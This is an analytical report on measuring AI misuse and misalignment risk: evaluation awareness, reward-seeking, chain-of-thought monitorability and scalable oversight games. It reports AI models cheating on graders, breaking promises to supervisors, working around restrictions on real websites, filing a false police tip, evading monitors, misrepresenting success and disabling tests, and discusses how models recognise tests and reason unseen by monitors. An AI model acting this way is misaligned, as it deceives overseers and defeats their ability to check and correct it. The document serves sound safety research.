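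Murray and colleagues cite work by Mikel Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyber attacks to find the steps where AI saves attackers the most effort. This helps modelers choose scenarios, but it doesn't measure the losses that AI added. Murray and colleagues judged in late 2025 that incident reports specific to AI were too scarce for robust statistics. In May 2026, Aguirre and colleagues were still calling for a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

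In biology, the main evidence is the lack of attacks, which puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Ten years without a major human-caused outbreak would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. Ruling out the 0.7% that forecasters associate with a large uplift would take over 400 years without one. Outbreak records could not distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 0.7% in time to be useful, especially while AI models keep changing.

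### Guesses that can be wrong

A sceptic can fairly call all these numbers formalised guesses. In SaferAI's models, much of the input came from a language model playing invented experts, and multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable. The output looks like a measurement because it is a dollar figure with a range, and people may keep quoting it after they have forgotten the advice not to use it for decisions.

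SaferAI replies that decisions about AI depend on guesses in any case, and explicit guesses can be tested. Nobody can refute the statement that a model "significantly" increases risk, but the forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with AI was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be wrong. Many of the forecasters then changed their minds about outbreaks. Their estimates also moved closer together, though this may partly reflect conformity, because they had seen each other's answers as well as the results.

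Critics have also found mistakes in climate damage estimates, including those in the retracted *Nature* study, and researchers still disagree about the damage despite decades of weather and economic data. For AI, trials have tested only one of the four terms, mostly with novices and now-outdated models.

The formula is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating total harm. A safeguard that halves every attacker's chance of success halves expected harm, no matter how many attackers there are or how much damage each success does. A developer can therefore use the formula to choose between two safeguards of similar cost. A government deciding whether to require either one would also want to know whether it prevents $10 million of harm a year or $10 billion, which depends on the terms nobody has measured.

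## Whether measured misbehaviour tracks misalignment risk

In the misuse estimates, a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. With misalignment, the system takes the harmful action on its own, so an estimate needs a term for how often it tries. For a single task, a simple version is

expected harm = chance of trying × chance of success × chance that nobody stops it × damage

The first term is the model's disposition, the second is its capability, and the third depends on oversight. A capability index is mainly evidence about the second term. The numbers in this table are invented.

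| Invented case | Tries | Succeeds | Nobody stops it | Harmful outcomes per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Newer model, weaker oversight | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| Newer model, same oversight | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 80% | 10% | 8 |

The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often as the older model. It does slightly less harm than the older model if oversight stays the same, but more than twice as much if oversight weakens. Neither a rising capability score nor a falling rate of misbehaviour is enough to show whether the risk is rising or falling.

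A model's disposition may also change as it becomes more capable. A stronger model misunderstands fewer instructions, but it can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four controlled environments in which language models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, or to claim that wrong answers were right. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the models used the shortcut more often.

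METR's first Frontier Risk Report split the problem in a similar way, into means, motive and opportunity. According to the research newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, METR found that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, in which an agent keeps running without permission, but lacked the robustness to sustain one. Motive also depends on how a model is set up. An earlier issue, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, reports that one change to the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, raised the measured rate of scheming from 0% to 59%.

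### Early laws and reversals

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. The reward model imitates the judge imperfectly, and a language model optimised hard against it starts to exploit the imperfections. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI fitted one of the few quantitative laws in this area to that effect of optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

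To measure the damage, Gao and colleagues had to know the true score, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised a language model against these imitations, and scored the results with the original. When the optimisation consisted of generating n answers and picking the one the imitation liked best, the true score followed

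true score = d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The constant α is the initial gain from optimising, and β is how quickly exploitation reduces that gain.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula puts the peak true score at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a true score about a third below that peak, although the chosen answer scores even higher on the imitation. The fitted constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, much as loss changes with compute.

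This law has a functional form and fitted constants, but Gao and colleagues could fit it only because they had built the judge themselves. In commercial training, the standard is what people actually want, and nobody can score 60,000 answers against that. The law also describes a decline in answer quality, which is very different from an AI system working against its developers.

Other researchers looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, the largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Entrants in a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, found 11 tasks with the same pattern. Jason Wei and colleagues then tried those tasks on a model trained with more compute. Performance kept falling with scale on only four of them,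 and on six it fell and then recovered.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks closely track capability. They combined ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model and compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the rank correlation among chat models was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

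More capable models scored worse than less capable ones on TruthfulQA in 2021 and better in 2024. Post-training had changed in between, and the sign of the relation changed with it. Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether sensitivity is nearer 2 °C or 5 °C, but they expect it to be positive whichever fuel is burned.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examines how errors change with scale. It splits errors into a systematic part, which is the same on every attempt, and a random part, which varies between attempts. Two models can both fail 30% of the time, one by always failing the same 30 questions out of 100 and the other by failing each question on 30% of attempts. A model with a consistent wrong aim would look more like the first.

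Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more random the longer models reasoned and acted. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were less consistent. These results are mildly reassuring about the risk of models coherently pursuing a wrong aim, but less so about accidents. A single error rate can therefore also hide a change in which kind of failure is more common.

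### Models that side with the grader

A model can behave well because it aims at what its developers want, or because it aims at whatever the automatic grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell these aims apart by watching the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second aim reward-seeking and present a way to measure it.

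Researchers generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results to see whose preference the model followed. Most of the preferences were about style and had no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a capable model may interpret a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

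They first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, although the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

Then they applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions favoured the grader more, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain on the other two.

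One test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by using that tool. The test measured how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version of the model and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. Someone who tested only with the belief in the right-hand column would have concluded that the model became more honest during training, because its rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late version.

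Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In one coding test, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preference by a margin of 33 percentage points, and training it to exploit flawed tests raised the margin to 86 points. The same kind of training raised the margin for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 only from 2 points to 15.

The study measures how a model's disposition changes with training, which most misbehaviour scores do not. But it covers one run, mostly on coding tasks, and the o3 OpenAI released also had safety training. The results can't be used to calculate how much a given amount of reinforcement learning would increase grader-following in the next model. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, because companies are expanding reinforcement learning and because tracking the grader earns reward in almost any environment.

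### How a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

Two recent projects try to turn that expectation into mathematics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. If selection alone is at work, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less likely, and Cov is their covariance. The trait need not earn any reward itself. It spreads if it tends to occur in answers that earn reward for other reasons.

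Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and each round of training makes those answers 10% more likely relative to the rest. If that advantage stays the same, the share rises to 21.6% after one round and 63% after 20. Reasoning about the grader may be only a by-product of careful work, but training strengthens both.

In a simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, traits behaved as the equation predicts, rising when they correlated positively with reward and falling when they correlated negatively. The paper then tests the equation on small language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the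 team verified it on several reinforcement learning setups.

The variety of training may matter as much as its amount. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 steps of reinforcement, whereas the habit of working out what the grader rewards can get all 1,000. With 1,000 environments, each local trick gets one step, and the general habit can still get 1,000. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework makes the same prediction for a fixed amount of compute.

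In the forum post's model, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so even a habit that starts out very rare can become dominant if training is varied enough. This is a scaling law for a disposition, though so far only in a toy model. The Price equation exactly describes one step of training, but forecasting a whole run also requires knowing how the covariance will change. Researchers can also track only the traits they have thought to score.

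### Scores across model generations

Companies publish a system card, a long document reporting test results, with each major model. On several recent measures, the newest models misbehave less. *RSI真的来了！*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports Pachocki's view that GPT-6 Astra is clearly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was a poor starting point. Højmark and colleagues note that METR had detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

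*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models also cheat less. On a benchmark of tasks that invite cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. On almost every task, Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero.

peralice then took one of the few tasks on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the model before it, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). On a different task, which nobody had designed as a trap but which had a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw anyway. peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on traps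 that it can recognise. This is a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's audits show that models are increasingly aware of being tested. An automated investigator examines each transcript along with the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

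| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that the system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. If awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave slightly better in 43% of audits, the other results are a little flattering. If it turned serious misbehaviour into good behaviour in those audits, they are nearly worthless as a forecast of ordinary use.

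### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

The rate of misbehaviour in a set of tests is a mixture:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose a model recognises 20% of tests as tests, misbehaves in 1% of those, and misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise. Its measured rate is 8.2%. If the next model recognises 80% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 2.8%, but its rate in ordinary use is still 10%. A model that still recognised only 20% of tests but misbehaved about a third as often in the rest would also have a measured rate of 2.8%.

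Models are probably recognising a growing share of tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, summarised in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looked fake or a task was a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave). This is more worrying than a general sense of being tested, because a model that can pick out the alignment tests could behave well in those and do its best in the capability tests, and both sets of scores would look good.

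Evaluation awareness may also grow predictably with model size. An unsigned summary on Longterm Wiki reports that it follows a power law across 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. If the law holds for frontier models, a trend in alignment scores partly reflects model size, as scores on many of Ren's safety benchmarks did.

A carbon dioxide sensor gives the same reading whatever the measurement is for, and technicians can check it against a cylinder of gas with a known concentration. In alignment research, the closest substitute for that cylinder is a model with a planted disposition, like the three on which Højmark and colleagues tried their method. Descriptions of the sensor also don't change the air, whereas the May and June newsletter reports that training on texts about evaluation design made models score as safer on benchmarks, and training on texts about monitors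 made them evade monitors.

Safety evaluations can make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

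This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. If so, the bias depends on what a model believes a test is for, and a single correction factor for "evaluation awareness" would not work even for one model.

Researchers can try to remove a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. According to Longterm Wiki, doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested from 80% to between 0 and 40%, and raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1 and 9%. According to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately in Opus 4.6, leaving it worse than Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5.

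Suppressing evaluation awareness may also make the model less intelligent, which could change its behaviour. Anthropic therefore compared the effect with that of random interference, and a commenter on Ivanov's post thinks a control that reduced performance equally would settle the matter. Another commenter points out that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment tests this way. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, in its review of Opus 4.6, named evaluation awareness as its main concern and rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

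A simpler method is to tell the model that the situation is real, and *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes such an experiment. In each run, the model is told in a memo whether it is in an evaluation or in production, and then has up to 20 turns to act. But a model that is good at spotting tests has no reason to believe the memo.

### Incidents outside designed tests

Real misbehaviour avoids some of these problems. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of this happened during evaluations, but those evaluations were not meant to test what Claude would do to other people's websites. Anthropic called the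 impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A single incident of this kind can refute the claim that a model never does something, or that a company would notice immediately if it did. Incidents also reveal gaps that a test designer might not have thought of. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, they followed the rule against manipulating people but broke almost every other rule, according to 华尔街见闻. A test that covered only deception of humans might have given those models a good score.

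Incident counts are much weaker evidence of a trend because, as with misuse, they also depend on the amount of use and the chance of detection. Suppose agents complete a million tasks one year, misbehave seriously in 1 in 10,000, and are caught a fifth of the time, which makes 20 reported incidents. The next year they complete 10 million tasks, misbehave seriously in 1 in 50,000, and are caught half the time, which makes 100. Reports have risen fivefold even though agents misbehave in a fifth as many of their tasks. A company that searches its records carefully will also look worse than one that does not.

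Even using real websites in an evaluation does not fully remove the problem of models' awareness of being tested. A model may mistake a real website for part of the simulation and behave more recklessly than it would if it knew the consequences were real.

A sample of ordinary work is better evidence when the total number of sessions is known. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading a monitor in about 2%, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Agents merged changes without authorisation, claimed approvals they did not have, and sometimes disabled a test after reasoning that they should not. If the sessions were a random sample and were classified correctly, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

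Repeating that measurement for each new generation would show a trend in misbehaviour that does not depend on artificial traps, but it would provide little evidence about the rarest and worst actions. Finding no cases in 8,600 sessions rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 2,900. If agents ran 10 million sessions a year, more than 3,000 cases a year would still be possible.

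### Better models or worse measurements

There are good reasons to believe models have improved. Companies train directly against the misbehaviour they find, and some of this training seems to carry over to new situations. In work described in the May and June newsletter, explaining to models why they should behave in a certain way, across varied contexts, generalised better than only showing them what to do. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study whether rewarding truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, in fields such as health and education, also produces good behaviour in very different situations. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved better in real use than in tests, so test results do not always overstate how well models behave.

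According to 华尔街见闻's summary of Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), the effects of such training might not last because rewarding good behaviour works mainly in the situations that training covers, and good behaviour learned from pretraining can break down under heavy optimisation. Højmark and colleagues add that training a reward-seeker to behave may only teach it what graders reward in particular settings. In either case, scores could improve much more than the behaviour that matters.

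peralice's figures show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Without the added line, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%, which looks like progress. But suppose Fable 5.2 is no better than its predecessor when it does not recognise a test, and cheats 7% of the time when it does. It would then score 34% if it recognised 46% of the attempts as tests. Genuine improvement with no recognition fits the same number, and so does any mixture of the two.

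The evidence that tests are becoming less valid is more direct than the evidence that models' dispositions are improving. Mythos 5.2's audits and METR's comparison of 55 evaluations both measured whether models recognise that they are being tested, whereas most of the evidence for better behaviour comes from tests that such recognition can distort. The falling misbehaviour scores therefore can't safely be taken at face value, but this doesn't establish that the underlying behaviour has stayed the same or got worse.

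Companies have begun to look for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployments and the monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluations and production directly. If the rate of misbehaviour falls as fast in real sessions as in tests, the cause is unlikely to be that models have become better at recognising tests.

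Outsiders have had less information to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more thorough arrangement, agreed in November 2026. Transluce staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well its alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

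## How oversight changes as models improve

The chance that somebody stops a harmful action depends partly on whether overseers can anticipate it, which they do partly by reading the model's written reasoning. As pretraining loss falls, models can solve longer tasks without writing their reasoning down. This relationship is the closest researchers have come so far to a measured coefficient linking an input trend to a component of misalignment risk.

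### What written reasoning reveals

A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in a row before it has to produce a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem within that limit. They write intermediate results in a chain of thought, read them back and continue from there, much as a person does on scratch paper. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of calculation in a row for each token, but with a 1,000-token chain of thought it can do up to 100,000.

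A model has to write notes to work through hard problems, and overseers can learn something about its plans from them. OpenAI has caught misbehaviour during training by reading such notes, and many people argued that closer reading would have stopped the Hugging Face hack much sooner. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the notes a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

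*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a report of tests run in September, shows how much an agent's written reasoning can matter to a monitor. In two of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra monitored another agent's work for sabotage. When it could read both the agent's reasoning and its actions, it caught 99% of the sabotage, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless work. When it could read only the actions, it caught 54%. Astra had to give its verdicts without any written reasoning of its own, and a monitor with more time to think might catch more sabotage from the actions alone.

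Baker and colleagues at OpenAI combine the two kinds of error by multiplying the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of harmless work it lets through. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Astra's results come to about 0.98 with the reasoning and 0.53 without it. Their paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also finds that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, which is a reason to worry about models that need to write less.

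### The relation with pretraining loss

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, including Pachocki as a senior author. They studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains (controllability).

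Lower pretraining loss and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. So a company that stopped lowering pretraining loss and focused on reinforcement learning could still end up with models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

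The proxies are imperfect because they measure what a model can work out without notes, and a model with that ability may still write notes when it has the chance. Its actions remain visible whether or not it does.

A forum post of 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), tested the relation on models from other developers. It collects evidence that a base model's loss is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The post measures this ability as a time horizon, as METR does, except that the model has to answer without a chain of thought. draganover wants every leading company to publish this relation for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

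These figures come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary of draganover's post. The summary appeared on a satirical website whose articles are written by an AI model, so it is less reliable than the post itself. draganover compared 25 open-weight models by measuring their loss on code, documents and chat messages from inside one alignment team, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The post estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without any visible reasoning. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks this way by 2027.

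Barlark describes the plotted relation as linear and the growth it implies as exponential. That fits a formula like

time horizon = H × 2^((L₀ − L) / k)

where H is the time horizon at a starting loss of L₀, L is the new loss, and k is the fall in loss that doubles the horizon. Here k is the sensitivity parameter. Suppose, to invent a value, that k is 0.05. A model that starts at 25 minutes would reach 50 minutes once its loss had fallen by 0.05, and 100 minutes after a fall of 0.10. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so each doubling would take about four months. If k were 0.10, it would take about eight.

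Lower loss may not be what causes the growth in unwritten reasoning, even if the two are strongly correlated. Models with lower loss tend to be larger, with more layers, and more layers allow more calculation before the model has to write anything. If depth is the cause, a company could lower a model's loss with better training data and see less growth in unwritten reasoning than the formula predicts. To find out, researchers would have to compare models of the same depth with different losses, or models of different depths with the same loss.

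Outsiders also have trouble measuring the outcome because companies don't always let customers switch off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, draganover left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions, and for the rest marked an answer wrong whenever the model had reasoned. This keeps written reasoning out of the results, but it could make the remaining models look slightly less capable than they are.

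### Half an hour, give or take

The September tests of GPT-6 Astra show how uncertain time horizons are. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to the decline in a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and a model that succeeds at nearly every task shows little decline. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gave a 50% time horizon of two and a half hours, but the error range had no upper limit.

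To get a usable estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. The estimated time horizon then drops to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes. The paper concludes that the true figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

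One commenter asked what evidence supports the assumption, since the curve fitted to the real data predicts something else. The reply was that Astra still fails many short puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen grids (a similar number puzzle), so it would be surprising if it could do a two-day task without notes. The argument is sensible, but it means the upper end of the range comes mainly from judgement.

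The 50% figure also leaves out a lot of variation. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half. Astra's horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task, ranging from 15 seconds on KenKen to between one and a half and three hours on the test where it looked for sabotage from actions alone.

Commenters disagreed about what a model could do with that much unwritten thought. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think about how to begin, and that a model on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is not enough to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors if the company is reasonably competent, but still found the trend extremely concerning. They disagree about the danger despite accepting roughly the same estimate of unwritten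 reasoning time, because nobody has measured how much harm a model could do undetected with a given amount of it.

### When the architecture changes

Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. Hashim explains that it lets a model do more of its thinking before it has to write anything. A model with 100 layers that runs through them twice for each token does 200 rounds of calculation in a row with the same number of parameters. Companies have a commercial reason to want this, because it makes smaller, cheaper models perform better.

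The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki answered that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is reassuring about depth, but less so about unwritten reasoning, because a better-trained model can do more in each round of calculation. In the September tests, Astra followed chains of up to ten linked lookups without notes and made no mistakes in 1,000 questions. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought also revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

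draganover fitted the relation between loss and unwritten reasoning to the models that came before Astra, and then checked where the newer ones fell. By Barlark's account, GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the earlier line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. Ordinary scatter almost never produces gaps that large. OpenAI's published fit includes Astra, which makes the model look as if it were on trend.

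A forecaster who knew the old line and Astra's loss would therefore have badly underestimated how much Astra could do without notes. No company can change climate sensitivity with one design decision. As with post-training, an analyst could look for a loss equivalent, but could only measure it after someone had built and tested the model.

This also gives Pachocki's proposed limits on loss a justification beyond guesses about which capabilities will appear, because lower loss itself seems to weaken the kind of monitoring that companies now use. On draganover's reading, halting improvements in loss is probably necessary to stop the growth of unwritten reasoning, but it would not be enough, since companies could still change the architecture.

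### Weaker overseers and stronger models

Even if a model's reasoning stays readable, a person or another model still has to read it. Companies now commonly use one AI agent to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). How well the monitoring works then depends on the difference in ability between the two agents.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on that difference. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. Each model got a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do, and the overseer's chance of winning is

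p = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

A second formula connects skill at a game to general ability, which Engels and colleagues take from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Below some minimum ability, a model's rating in the game stays flat. Above it, the rating rises in a straight line,

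game rating = starting rating + slope × (general ability − minimum ability)

until the model has mastered the game and the rating goes flat again. If both sides start level and have a slope of 0.5, an attacker 400 points ahead in general ability is only 200 ahead in the game.

The success rates below are for overseeing a model 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability. They already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

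| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

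The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The low figure for backdoor code comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the games the models played, in which even the strongest attackers hardly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time. Stronger models were no better at hiding a working flaw, and won more often only because more of their flaws worked.

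Nested oversight helps most when the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an attacker of equal general ability, and the target model is 400 points stronger. In a single step, the two are evenly matched and the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives the overseer a 76% chance of winning each step and a 58% chance of winning both. Without the initial advantage, adding the second step lowers the overseer's chance of success from 9% to 6%.

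Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of these games will eventually estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. If each round of oversight failed 10% of the time and a single failure were permanent, the chance that humans were still in control would fall below half after seven rounds. But the models in the games act against the overseer because researchers instruct them to. The calculation therefore assumes that a model will work against its overseer, and would overstate the risk from one that seldom or never does.

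A company can also partly choose the input, which is the difference in ability between a model and its monitor, whereas nobody can choose how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The company can keep that difference small by using its newest trustworthy model as the monitor. However, it may not know which of its newest models are trustworthy, and it would rely partly on their written reasoning to find out.

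### What lower visibility does to risk

The relation between loss and unwritten reasoning is the closer of the two to climate sensitivity, because its cause is a trend that companies already measure. Both quantities have units, and there is a physical reason to expect unwritten reasoning to increase as loss falls, at least where extra layers account for part of the change. There is less evidence for how fast the horizon grows as loss falls than for its length in a given model. UK AISI's estimate for Astra, based only on mathematics, is 30 minutes, which is close to the September estimate, but agreement about one model doesn't establish the rate of growth.

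Nobody has yet measured the next link, between how long a model can work without notes and how much sabotage a monitor misses. In the sabotage test, removing the reasoning altogether made the monitor miss 46 times as many cases, so 46 times as much sabotage would get past the monitor if agents attempted it equally often. A model that can work for 25 minutes without notes falls somewhere between the results with and without reasoning, but nobody knows where. The amount of sabotage missed also depends on how often the model attempts it. A model with good aims does no harm by thinking silently, so the relation describes only whether overseers could see misbehaviour if it occurred.

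During pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make frontier models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated when it warned of this in May.

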